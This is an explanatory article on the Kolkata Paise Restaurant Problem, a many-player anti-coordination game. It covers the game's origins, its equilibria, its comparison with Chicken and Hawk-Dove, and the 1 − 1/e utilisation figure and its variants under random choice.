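# The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem: an anti-coordination game with many players and many choices

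## What is the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem?

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem is a problem in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each day, N customers choose among N restaurants, each of which can feed one customer. They all choose at the same time, without consulting one another. There are enough meals for everyone, but when several customers choose the same restaurant, only one of them eats, and other restaurants have nobody to feed. If everyone picks at random and N is large, only about 63% of customers eat.

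The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem, or Kolkata game, is an anti-coordination game, meaning that players do best by choosing differently from one another. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) gives the simplest example, in which two players choose between two actions and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The Kolkata game has the same aim, but with any number of players and as many choices as players.

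### The restaurants and the rules

The restaurants were real. According to Live History India's *Kolkata's Pice Hotels*, they spread across the city in the early 20th century to feed migrant workers who had left their families to find jobs. A pice was 1/64 of a rupee, very little even then. Diners sat on straw mats and ate off banana leaves. A few of the restaurants are still open.

Chakrabarti and Sinha (2021) describe the origin of the game in *Development of Econophysics*. (Bikas Chakrabarti is the Kolkata physicist who invented the game, and econophysics applies the methods of statistical physics to economic questions.) Day labourers walked to lunch to save the fare. Each restaurant cooked only a small number of dishes, so a labourer who found a crowd there might get nothing, and walking to another restaurant meant getting back to work late. The labourers had no mobile phones to ask where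 others were going, but they all knew which restaurants served tastier food for the same price.

The standard rules are the ones that Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, laid down:

1. There are N customers and N restaurants. Each restaurant has one meal a day, and all meals cost the same.
2. Every day each customer picks one restaurant. All of them pick at once and without talking, though they may know what happened on earlier days.
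3. A customer who arrives alone eats. If several arrive, the restaurant feeds one of them, drawn at random, and the rest go without until the next day.

The game simplifies how the real eateries worked. They priced every item separately, down to the banana leaf, whereas the game sets one price everywhere so that price doesn't affect anyone's choice. The game also limits each restaurant to one meal. Chakrabarti and Sinha hold that any other fixed number would leave the problem's character unchanged. That seems right about its character but not its numerical results, since a chance crowd matters less at a restaurant with fifty meals than at a restaurant with one.

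Papers differ on what happens in a collision, when two or more customers arrive at the same restaurant on the same day. In the standard game, the restaurant still feeds one of them. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), it feeds none of them, and a restaurant counts as used only if exactly one customer comes. A figure for the share of restaurants in use is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the paper used.

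### A game with three customers

In a small example, three customers, Amit, Bela and Chandan, choose among restaurants numbered 1 to 3. We assume for now that the meals are equally good. A customer's payoff is 1 for getting a meal and 0 for getting none. When n customers choose the same restaurant, each has a 1/n chance of getting its only meal, so each has an expected payoff of 1/n.

A strategy is a customer's plan for choosing. With a pure strategy, the customer picks one option for certain, such as "go to restaurant 2". With a mixed strategy, the customer picks at random with set probabilities, as when Bela rolls a die to give each restaurant a one-in-three chance. The game is one-shot if the three customers play for a single day, and repeated if they come back day after day and can react to what happened before.

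On any one day, the three customers can choose among the three restaurants in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. In six of these they all choose different restaurants, in 18 exactly two choose the same one, and in three they all choose the same one. The utilisation fraction, f, is the share of restaurants that serve someone that day, so it is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 in these cases. Because there are as many customers as restaurants, f is also the share of customers who eat. Some papers let the numbers of customers and restaurants differ and write λ for the number of customers per restaurant, which is 1 in the standard game.

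An outcome is socially efficient if every customer is at a different restaurant. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. All six efficient outcomes are Nash equilibria. For example, if Amit leaves restaurant 1 to join Bela at restaurant 2, his expected payoff drops from 1 to 1/2. The other 21 outcomes are not equilibria, because a customer who shares a restaurant can gain by moving to an empty one. If Amit and Bela are both at restaurant 1 and Chandan is at restaurant 2, Amit could move to restaurant 3 and eat for certain. The same reasoning works for any N, because whenever customers share a restaurant, another restaurant is empty. The pure-strategy equilibria are therefore exactly the efficient outcomes, as Chakrabarti and colleagues prove formally.

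The game is hard because it has six good outcomes, and Amit cannot tell which of them the other two are heading for. Reasoning alike doesn't help, since three people who all settle on "restaurant 1" end up in the same place. The odds get worse quickly as the numbers grow. With ten customers and ten restaurants, 3,628,800 of the ten billion possible outcomes are efficient, so customers choosing at random would reach one about once in 2,756 days.

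### The dictated solution

*Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) describes how a planner could solve the problem. The planner lines the customers up and sends the first to the best restaurant, the second to the second best, and so on. Each following day, everyone moves back one place in the queue and the last customer goes to the front. Amit, Bela and Chandan would eat at restaurants 1, 2 and 3 on the first day, at 2, 3 and 1 on the second, and at 3, 1 and 2 on the third. Everyone eats every day, and over N days each customer gets the best meal once and the worst meal once.

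Modellers set the planner's solution aside mainly because the Kolkata game is about what people manage when each decides alone, "in parallel or democratically" as Ghosh and colleagues put it, and the planner is not a player. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) also object, in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, that dictatorship needs an unrealistic amount of synchronisation and communication. That is surely true for labourers without phones, but not for a dispatcher who can message every driver in a fleet. Whether customers could run the same rotation by themselves is a separate question, though the rules allow them to try.

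The dictated solution remains a useful benchmark for how many people eat and how soon. Convergence time, τ, is the number of days a repeated strategy takes for f to settle. Under a planner, it is zero. Chakrabarti and Sinha argue that a strategy whose convergence time grows in proportion to N is useless to a large society, however good the eventual outcome, because people do not live long enough. For example, if a city of a million customers needed a million daily lunches to converge, it would take about 2,700 years.

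### From a bar in Santa Fe to the restaurants of Kolkata

The game descends from a puzzle that the economist Arthur posed in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect an empty bar, they all go. Arthur concluded that the problem has no deductively rational solution and turned to simulation. He gave each simulated person a handful of rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person followed whichever rule had lately been most accurate. Attendance never settled down, but it averaged 60.

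Later work has qualified both results. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the average of 60 came from the unbiased set of rules Arthur gave the players, not from self-organisation. They also note that the argument against a rational solution excludes random decisions, and that going with probability 60/100 is a Nash equilibrium in a single round. Zambrano (2004) worked out the mixed-strategy equilibria and related them to Arthur's simulation. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur's aim was to build a toy problem that displayed indeterminacy, not to find a solution. He remarked in passing that the puzzle also fits "noontime lunch-room crowding".

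*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the El Farol bar problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose side A or side B and everyone on the less popular side gets a point. The threshold is half instead of 60%, and the two sides are interchangeable, unlike going to the bar and staying at home. Players remember only which side won the last few rounds. In runs with 1,001 players, longer memories made the numbers on each side swing less, so more people won. At most 500 of the 1,001 can win a round, whereas in the Kolkata game everybody can win on the same day.

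*Kolkata Restaurant Problem as a generalised El Farol Bar Problem* (Chakrabarti, 2007) extends the El Farol problem from one bar to many restaurants, but its rules differ from those listed above. Each restaurant has its own limit on how many people it can comfortably hold. When a crowd exceeds that limit, everyone who was there stays away for the next T evenings and spreads evenly over the other restaurants. The extra load can push another restaurant over its limit, then another, in an avalanche.

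If the restaurants' limits are spread evenly between zero and the largest limit, and T is so long that nobody comes back, the share of restaurants still in use settles at 1/2 + √(1/4 − p), where p is the starting crowd per restaurant as a fraction of the largest limit. At p = 0.16, 80% of restaurants stay in use. Above p = 1/4, the formula has no real value, and every restaurant fails.

Chakrabarti wanted to model the stock market, with restaurants standing for stocks. In market data, the frequency of large fluctuations falls off as the inverse cube of their size. He meant the model to reproduce this pattern, which the minority game did not, and it does so for large T. But this first version has no one-meal limit, random draw or agreed ranking, and its customers hardly choose, since the model distributes them among the restaurants.

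The standard game followed later in 2007, when Chakrabarti and three co-authors posted the rules given earlier; the journal *Physica A* published the paper in 2009. They name two differences from the minority game: customers have many choices instead of two, and they agree on a ranking of those choices. Games with many choices already existed. Grenager, Powers and Shoham had described one, the dispersion game, in 2002. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) explains that players of that game prefer whichever action the fewest others chose and have no favourites among the actions. Physicists had also extended the minority game to three or more options, but the number of options stayed fixed as the number of players grew. In the Kolkata game the number of restaurants grows with the number of customers, so even a huge city has one restaurant per customer.

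### Ranked or identical restaurants

Some papers keep the ranking and others drop it, and results from one kind do not carry over automatically to the other.

With a ranking, a meal at restaurant k is worth u_k to everyone, where u_1 is the largest value and u_N the smallest, and a customer who arrives with n − 1 others expects u_k/n. Chakrabarti and colleagues also require u_N to be more than half of u_1, so that an empty restaurant is always better than a shared one. If the three meals are worth 10, 9 and 8, Chandan, alone at the worst restaurant, would get only 10/2 = 5 by joining Amit at the best, so he stays where he is. If they are worth 10, 6 and 4, the condition fails. Amit and Chandan can then share restaurant 1, expecting 5 each, while Bela is at restaurant 2 and restaurant 3 is empty. No one gains by moving, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the meal at restaurant 3 is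 wasted.

Chakrabarti and colleagues exclude identical restaurants from their definition, calling that case "trivial". They explain in a later remark that if everyone who ate returns to the same restaurant, and everyone who missed out tries one that was empty, identical restaurants fill up within about N days and stay full. This rule requires customers to know which restaurants were empty, and without that knowledge the case is much less trivial.

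With ranked restaurants, they argue, even a perfect allocation breaks down the next day, because customers at the lower-ranked restaurants try for something better. This is an assumption about behaviour and does not follow from the equilibrium analysis. If the others keep to their restaurants, Chandan loses by moving on any day, so repeating the same efficient outcome forever is an equilibrium. Chandan still has reason to feel unfairly treated, because he gets 8 every day while Amit gets 10.

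It is not always clear whether a paper is studying the game with ranked or unranked restaurants. Ghosh and colleagues rank the restaurants and use the rank in some of their strategies, but their best probabilistic strategy, which fills about 80% of the restaurants, ignores it. Chakraborti and colleagues treat ranking as an additional complication. Chakrabarti and Sinha include ranking in their description of the problem but not in their new calculations, which count only who ate. The utilisation fraction also ignores rank, since it counts a meal at the worst restaurant the same as a meal at the best.

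## How does the game relate to Chicken and Hawk-Dove?

Writers often introduce the Kolkata game by comparing it to two better-known games. Harlalka and Griffin (2025), in *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, call it an anti-coordination game "like Chicken or Hawk-Dove". Some people make the stronger claim that the Kolkata game with only two customers is Chicken. This is easy to check because a game with two players and two options fits in a four-cell table.

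### Chicken and Hawk-Dove

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If both swerve they draw, and if neither does they crash. A university teaching page, *Review of Strategic Situations*, uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is Amit's and the second is Bela's.

| | Bela swerves | Bela goes straight |
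|---|---|---|
| **Amit swerves** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **Amit goes straight** | +2, −2 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two pure equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The driver who goes straight has nothing to gain by swerving, and the one who swerves would get −10 instead of −2 by going straight.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. A player who randomises must expect the same payoff from both options, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse one. If Bela goes straight with probability q, Amit expects −2q from swerving and 2(1 − q) − 10q from going straight. These are equal at q = 1/5. When both drivers go straight one time in five, each expects −0.4, and they crash in one meeting in 25.

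Biologists use Hawk-Dove to study animals that contest a prize, such as food or territory, worth V. Under the rules Jones gives, two doves split the prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning. In the usual version, the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, where C is greater than V. A hawk's expected payoff against another hawk is therefore (V − C)/2. The table gives the formulas, with the values for V = 2 and C = 4 in brackets.

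| | Bela plays Hawk | Bela plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Amit plays Hawk** | (V − C)/2 each (−1 each) | V, 0 (2, 0) |
| **Amit plays Dove** | 0, V (0, 2) | V/2 each (1 each) |

The pure equilibria are again the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose Bela plays Hawk with probability h. Amit expects h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V from Hawk and (1 − h)V/2 from Dove, and these are equal when h = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, each plays Hawk half the time and expects 0.5. If they took turns playing Hawk, each would average 1. The difference is due to fights, which happen in a quarter of their meetings and give the pair a combined payoff of −2.

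Two doves would also get 1 each, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could get 2 by turning hawk. The game also depends on the injury C being larger than the prize V. If C were smaller, Hawk would be the better choice whatever the other player did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Game theorists treat Chicken and Hawk-Dove as the same game because their payoffs have the same order. In both, a player does best by standing firm while the other yields, next best when both yield, worse by yielding alone, and worst when neither yields.

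### The Kolkata game with two customers

Suppose first that the two restaurants are identical and a meal is worth 1. Amit and Bela get 1 each if they choose different restaurants and expect 1/2 each if they choose the same one. There are two pure equilibria, one for each way of splitting up, and a mixed one in which both toss a fair coin. In the mixed equilibrium they choose the same restaurant half the time, so each expects 0.75, and on average 75% of the restaurants serve someone.

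Now suppose restaurant 1 is better, so that a meal there is worth u_1 and a meal at restaurant 2 is worth u_2. As in the standard game, u_2 is less than u_1 but more than half of it.

| | Bela at restaurant 1 | Bela at restaurant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Amit at restaurant 1** | u_1/2, u_1/2 | u_1, u_2 |
| **Amit at restaurant 2** | u_2, u_1 | u_2/2, u_2/2 |

The two outcomes in which they split up are still the pure equilibria. To find the mixed one, let p be the probability that Bela goes to restaurant 1. Amit then expects:

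- p(u_1/2) + (1 − p)u_1 = u_1(2 − p)/2 at restaurant 1;
- p·u_2 + (1 − p)(u_2/2) = u_2(1 + p)/2 at restaurant 2.

Setting the two equal gives p = (2u_1 − u_2)/(u_1 + u_2).

With u_1 = 3 and u_2 = 2, each customer chooses the better restaurant with probability p = 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 3 × (2 − 0.8)/2 = 1.8. If they took turns at the better restaurant, each would average 2.5. Both choose the same restaurant on 68% of days (0.8² + 0.2²), leaving the other empty, so the average utilisation fraction is 66%.

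If both customers ignored the ranking and tossed a fair coin, 75% of the restaurants would be in use on average, and each customer would expect a payoff of 1.875, slightly more than in equilibrium. But neither has reason to keep tossing the coin, because against an opponent who does, restaurant 1 has an expected payoff of 2.25 and restaurant 2 only 1.5.

Because u_2 is more than half of u_1, a customer does better at restaurant 2 when the other goes to restaurant 1, just as the costly injury in Hawk-Dove makes Dove the better reply to Hawk. If the meals were worth 3 and 1, both customers would go to restaurant 1 every day.

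Some papers use a harsher collision rule, under which a restaurant with two customers feeds neither. With u_1 = 3 and u_2 = 2, the customers then get 3 and 2 if they split up and 0 if they collide, and the mixed equilibrium moves to p = 0.6. Customers collide on 52% of days instead of 68%, but each customer's expected payoff falls to 1.2 because nobody eats after a collision.

### Is the two-customer game Chicken?

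If going to restaurant 1 corresponds to driving straight and going to restaurant 2 corresponds to swerving, Amit's preferences in the two games compare as follows.

| Amit's preference | Chicken | Kolkata game, ranked restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Best | He goes straight, Bela swerves | He is at restaurant 1, Bela at 2 |
| Second | Both swerve | He is at restaurant 2, Bela at 1 |
| Third | He swerves, Bela goes straight | Both are at restaurant 1 |
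| Worst | Both go straight | Both are at restaurant 2 |

The two-player Kolkata game resembles Chicken. Both games have two pure equilibria, each player prefers a different one, and players who randomise lose a good part of the payoff they could have had. But the payoffs are ordered differently. If both players hold back, they get their second-best result in Chicken and their worst in the Kolkata game, because they meet at the worse restaurant.

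Yielding is also less bad in the Kolkata game than in Chicken. A driver who always swerves gets −2, which is worse than the −0.4 he can expect from the mixed equilibrium, so he would rather gamble than agree to be the loser. In the restaurant example, Amit gets 2 if he always takes the worse restaurant and an average of 1.8 in the mixed equilibrium, so he would do better to let Bela always have the good restaurant than to keep randomising. The same is true whenever u_2 is more than half of u_1, because the mixed equilibrium then gives each customer 3u_1u_2/(2(u_1 + u_2)), which is less than u_2.

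*Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to measure how much conflict each game contains. It splits a two-player game into two tables that add up to the original. In the common-interest table, both players get the average of their two payoffs. The conflict table contains what is left, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, the common-interest payoff is −1 when two hawks meet and 1 otherwise. In the conflict table, a hawk that meets a dove gains 1 and the dove loses 1. Two doves therefore have no shared reason to change strategy, and if one becomes a hawk, it gains only what the other loses.

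In the Kolkata game with meals worth 3 and 2, the common-interest payoff is 2.5 if the customers split up, 1.5 if they meet at restaurant 1 and 1 if they meet at restaurant 2. In the conflict table, only 0.5 passes from one customer to the other. Splitting up raises each customer's common-interest payoff by at least 1, so they have more to gain by avoiding each other than by winning the better meal. With identical restaurants, the conflict table is all zeros.

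### Its place among two-player games

The standard catalogue of such games dates from 1966, when Rapoport and Guyer classified the 78 two-by-two games in which each player ranks all four outcomes without ties. For each game, they identified a "natural outcome" where they expected play to begin. They assumed that if neither player has an option that is always better, and several outcomes are efficient, each player picks the option whose worst case is least bad. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) describes their method and extends it to games with ties.

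In Chicken the cautious option is to swerve, because the worst case is then −2 instead of −10. In the ranked Kolkata game it is to go to restaurant 1, where the worst case is 1.5 instead of 1. In both games, two cautious players reach an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, so both games fall into the category that Rapoport and Guyer called two equilibria without an equilibrium outcome. At this level of detail, people who liken the Kolkata game to Chicken are right.

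Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, drew a finer distinction. He took the symmetric games in which the players' favourite outcomes differ, of which there are four, and named them by what happens when one player alone leaves the natural outcome:

- The **exploiter** gains and the other player loses. This is Chicken, where a driver who stops swerving goes from 0 to +2 and the other drops to −2.
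- The **leader** gains, and so does the other player, but by less.
- The **hero** gains, and the other player gains more.
- The **martyr** loses and the other player gains. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two-customer Kolkata game with ranked restaurants is Rapoport's Hero. If Amit and Bela are both at restaurant 1, they expect 1.5 each. If only Amit leaves, he gets 2 and Bela gets 3, so both gain but Bela gains more. If both leave, they get 1 each, which is worse than if both had stayed.

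Leader and Hero are forms of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Renaming one player's options turns this game of meeting into one of avoiding each other. Böörs and colleagues describe alternating between the two equilibria as the fair and cooperative way to play Leader and Hero repeatedly. They also report that in experiments by Rapoport and others in the 1970s, people chose the cautious option much more often in Hero than in Leader. If that pattern carries over to restaurants, two customers would tend to crowd into the better one, as they do in the mixed equilibrium.

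*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* offers another reason to expect crowding. It uses a theory in which players weigh how likely the other is to make the same choice as they do. With the Chicken payoffs above, a driver who puts that chance above 2/7 should swerve, so two drivers who think they are alike avoid the crash. In the ranked Kolkata game, the same calculation always favours restaurant 1, so two customers who think they are alike both go there. If Bela will copy Amit, he gets half of 3 at restaurant 1 instead of half of 2 at restaurant 2, and if she will do the opposite, he gets 3 instead of 2. The theory treats Bela's choice as tied to Amit's, which standard game theory doesn't allow when two people choose independently. If Bela is 90% likely to go to restaurant 1 whatever Amit does, he should go to restaurant 2.

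The 1966 catalogue leaves out games with tied payoffs, so it does not include the game with identical restaurants. In the extended classification, this game has no natural outcome because the payoffs don't favour either restaurant. *Review of Strategic Situations* calls this type a "problematic zero-conflict game". Amit and Bela both want to end up at different restaurants, but they can still choose the same one. Players in dispersion games also want the same outcome and can fail to reach it.

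### What changes with many customers

With two customers and two restaurants, half of the four possible outcomes are efficient. With N of each, N! outcomes are efficient, and each added customer and restaurant divides the efficient share of all outcomes by a factor that approaches e, about 2.72. Two customers who choose by coin toss take two days on average to end up at different restaurants, while a thousand choosing at random will practically never all do so.

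A customer who yields must also choose where to go instead, whereas a driver in Chicken has only one way to swerve. Suppose Amit, Bela and Chandan all turn up at restaurant 1, and the meals at restaurants 1, 2 and 3 are worth 10, 9 and 8. Two of them should leave, but they have no way to know which two. Even if Amit and Bela knew that it was them, both would prefer restaurant 2, and if both went there they would collide again while restaurant 3 stayed empty.

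Animals often settle a Hawk-Dove contest by a difference unrelated to strength. For example, the resident of a territory fights and the newcomer withdraws. The reverse rule is just as stable, and in one species of spider the resident leaves. Under either rule, which animal arrived first is enough to determine one of the two equilibria. A traffic light does the same for drivers at a crossing.

A single yes-or-no fact could divide a thousand customers into two groups of 500, but each group would still have to spread itself over 500 restaurants with no further guidance. Picking out one of the 1,000! efficient outcomes takes about 8,500 such facts, and together they must determine each customer's restaurant.

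Commitment weakens in the same way as the number of players grows. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken, because the other driver then has to swerve. The restaurant game's rules don't allow announcements, but if Amit could show Bela that he was going to restaurant 1, she would go to restaurant 2. With meals worth 3 and 2, she would even be better off than if they had both randomised. Among N customers, one such announcement removes only one person and one restaurant, and the other N − 1 customers face the same game over the remaining restaurants.

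An efficient arrangement is easier to maintain in the restaurant game than in Hawk-Dove. Two doves need some threat to stop either of them from turning hawk, but customers who all go to different restaurants need none, even if they rotate, because each day's arrangement is itself an equilibrium. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that a small group of rational customers could sustain any efficient outcome in the repeated game, but they assume that a large group could not, because no customer can count on what all the others will do. They therefore study simple rules that each customer can follow alone, starting with choosing at random.

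## Where does the figure of 1 - 1/e come from, and when does it change?

Suppose every customer ignores the ranking and the past, and each day picks one of the N restaurants at random with equal probability. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this the no-learning strategy. It needs no information and no time to settle, so it is the natural baseline for judging cleverer rules.

### The derivation

Take one restaurant and work out how likely it is that nobody comes.

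1. Amit picks this restaurant with probability 1/N, so he misses it with probability 1 − 1/N.
2. The N customers choose independently, so they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N.
3. The restaurant therefore serves someone with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.
4. The same is true of every restaurant, so the average utilisation fraction f is also 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.

Step 4 is valid even though the restaurants don't fill independently, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms affect one another. The restaurants do affect one another, since when one is empty, all the customers are at the others.

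With three customers, the formula gives f = 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 0.704, which is also the average of f over the 27 possible outcomes.

| Customers and restaurants (N) | Chance that a restaurant is empty | Average f |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| Limit for large N | 0.368 | 0.632 |

As N grows, each customer becomes less likely to choose a particular restaurant, but there are more customers who might, and the two effects almost cancel. For large N, the natural logarithm of 1 − 1/N is close to −1/N, so the logarithm of (1 − 1/N)^N is close to −1. This means (1 − 1/N)^N approaches 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and the average f approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

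The average exceeds its limit of 1 - 1/e by roughly 0.18/N, so it is about as low with 100 restaurants as with a million.

### Who ends up with whom

The average leaves out how the customers are spread. When N is large, the number of arrivals at a restaurant follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many independent people each have a small chance of doing it. With one customer per restaurant, a share 1/(n!·e) of the restaurants get exactly n arrivals, the formula in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (2023). For 1,000 customers and 1,000 restaurants, an average day looks like this:

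| Arrivals | Restaurants | Customers who eat | Customers who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 0 |
| 2 | 184 | 184 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 | 61 | 123 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 19 | 61 |
| Total | 1,000 | 632 | 368 |

About 37% of customers eat because they arrived alone, and another 26% collide with someone but win the draw.

Bela can get the same figure by calculating her own chance of eating. With probability 0.368 she is the only customer at her restaurant and is certain to eat. With probability 0.368 she meets one other customer and has one chance in two. With probability 0.184 she meets two others and has one chance in three. Multiplying the two probabilities in each case, and adding the results for every possible number of customers, gives 0.368 + 0.184 + 0.061 + 0.015 + …, which is again 0.632.

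### How much f varies from day to day

The number of restaurants in use varies from day to day. Mathematically, this is an old problem about throwing balls into boxes, which Clay (2026) uses for a question about shuffling cards in *On the statistics of random-to-top shuffles*. The formulas in that paper give f a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 0.312/√N in the Kolkata game.

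For N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0099, or about ten restaurants, so on roughly two days in three, between 622 and 642 restaurants serve someone. With 100 restaurants, the standard deviation is 0.031, so the fraction that serve someone varies more from day to day.

If restaurants filled independently, the standard deviation of the occupied fraction for N = 1,000 would be 0.015. The actual value is smaller because a customer who skips one restaurant must go to another.

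Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated 1,000 customers choosing at random for a million days. The daily values of f formed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centred on 0.63, as the theory predicts for large N. Ghosh and Chakrabarti later published an interactive version, *Kolkata Paise Restaurant (KPR) Problem*, on the Wolfram Demonstrations Project. It draws a histogram of f over 2,000 evenings and lets the user change how customers choose.

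An outcome is efficient when every customer goes to a different restaurant. Only N! of the N^N possible outcomes are efficient, so the probability of an efficient outcome is N!/N^N, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. For N = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻⁴³.

Chakrabarti and colleagues give the probability that every restaurant is used as e^(−N). This shrinks at the right exponential rate but omits a factor of √(2πN), which is about 25 at N = 100. The omission makes no practical difference because the probability is tiny either way. With 1,000 restaurants, filling all of them is 37 standard deviations above the average, and on the best day in a million, probably only about 680 would be in use.

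### When customers favour some restaurants

So far every restaurant has been equally likely to attract a customer. Suppose instead that customers favour the better restaurants, choosing each with a probability proportional to its place in the ranking, counted from the worst. The best restaurant then gets two customers on average, a middle-ranked restaurant gets one, and those near the bottom get almost none.

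The best restaurant is now empty on only 14% of days, but the bottom half of the ranking loses more than the top half gains. Ghosh and colleagues estimate f at 0.58, using a shortcut that pairs each good restaurant with a bad one. Averaging directly over all restaurants gives 0.568, which agrees with the 0.57 that Chakraborti and colleagues report.

Any other uneven pattern would also lower f, provided all customers use the same one. An extra expected customer increases a restaurant's chance of being used more if it is usually empty than if it is usually full, so evening out the probabilities raises f. Equal probabilities therefore maximize f when all customers follow the same rule and remember nothing. This does not show whether an individual customer has a reason to follow that rule.

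### More or fewer customers than restaurants

The derivation assumed equal numbers of customers and restaurants. With λ customers per restaurant, the average number of arrivals at each is λ instead of 1. In a large city, a share e^(−λ) of restaurants is then empty, and the share in use is 1 − e^(−λ).

When the number of customers per restaurant, λ, is not 1, the share of restaurants visited, 1 − e^(−λ), is no longer the share of customers who eat. Each visited restaurant feeds one customer, so a customer's chance of eating is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. Chakraborti and colleagues, who write g for λ, define f as the share of restaurants visited, so f can be high even when many customers miss lunch, if customers far outnumber restaurants.

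| Customers per restaurant (λ) | Share of restaurants used | Customer's chance of eating | Meals served, as a share of what a planner could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.432 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.317 | 0.950 |

The last column allows a fair comparison across the rows. With two customers per restaurant, a planner can feed only half of them, so the 43% that random choice feeds is close to the maximum. With one customer for every two restaurants, a planner could feed everybody, and random choice feeds 79%.

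Random choice compares worst with planning in the standard game, where there are as many customers as restaurants (λ = 1). It then fills about 63% as many restaurants as planning would. With fewer customers, each is less likely to choose the same restaurant as another, and with more, each restaurant usually gets at least one.

Feeding nearly all customers by random choice takes a lot of spare capacity, though. A city needs nearly five restaurants per customer to feed 90% of its customers and nearly ten to feed 95%, and most of those restaurants would be empty every day.

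### Restaurants with more than one meal

Real restaurants cooked more than one meal. Suppose each restaurant has c meals and there are cN customers, so there is still exactly one meal per person. If fewer than c people arrive at a restaurant, it throws food away, and if more than c arrive, some go hungry.

When c = 2, each restaurant has two meals and gets an average of two customers. Under the Poisson distribution, a restaurant gets no customers with probability 0.135, wasting two meals, and one customer with probability 0.271, wasting one. The expected waste is 2 × 0.135 + 0.271 = 0.541 meals out of two, or 27%.

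For any c, the same sum simplifies to c^c·e^(−c)/c!, which is the probability that exactly c customers arrive. The share of meals eaten is therefore 1 − c^c·e^(−c)/c!.

| Meals per restaurant (c) | Share of meals eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 72.9% |
| 10 | 87.5% |
| 50 | 94.4% |

The waste shrinks roughly as 0.4/√c. A restaurant that averages 50 customers typically gets about seven more or fewer, a small fraction of 50, whereas a restaurant that averages one customer often gets none or two.

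Chakraborti and colleagues call the generalisation to larger capacity "trivial". Larger capacity leaves the structure of the game much the same, but it changes the numbers considerably. Most of the loss disappears by the time each restaurant has ten meals, and labourers choosing at random among eateries with 50 lunches each would have gone hungry about one day in 18. The 63% figure therefore suits real systems in which each unit takes one user, or nearly so, such as taxis and parking bays, but not canteens.

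The same formula appears in *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022), a paper on optimisation. The correlation gap compares the value of independent random choices with that of coordinated choices when each choice keeps the same probability. If a resource can use at most ℓ of the choices, independent choices always achieve at least a share 1 − ℓ^ℓ·e^(−ℓ)/ℓ! of the coordinated value. The restaurants approach this minimum when there are many customers and exactly one meal for each, as in the Kolkata game.

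### A limit on the queue

Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried a version in which customers arrive one after another and each restaurant admits only a few to its queue. A customer who finds the queue full moves to another restaurant the same day. Once everyone is in a queue, each restaurant feeds one person from its queue.

With a limit of one, nobody can join an occupied restaurant, so everybody keeps walking until they find an empty one and f = 1. With a limit of two, f falls to 0.68 in simulations of 1,024 customers over a million days. As the limit rises further, f returns to 0.63.

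A short calculation confirms the middle figure. Let s be each restaurant's exposure to passing customers so far. A restaurant is then empty with probability e^(−s) and has one customer with probability s·e^(−s). Otherwise it has two and is closed to newcomers. The average number of customers per restaurant is 2 − (2 + s)e^(−s). The day ends when this average reaches 1, at s = 1.146. By then 32% of the restaurants are still empty, so f = 0.68. With a limit of three customers, the same method gives 0.64.

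The figure drops from 1 to 0.68 because a queue of two lets in a second customer, who then stops looking. Half of the people in full queues go without lunch, though they would have found an empty restaurant if they had kept searching.

Chakrabarti and colleagues take the variant as evidence that their results are robust, because every limit except one gives a figure near 0.63. The numbers support this, but the variant drops the rule that everybody chooses at the same moment. The figure changes a lot only when customers can see that a place is taken and walk on, which the labourers of Kolkata couldn't do and still be back at work on time.

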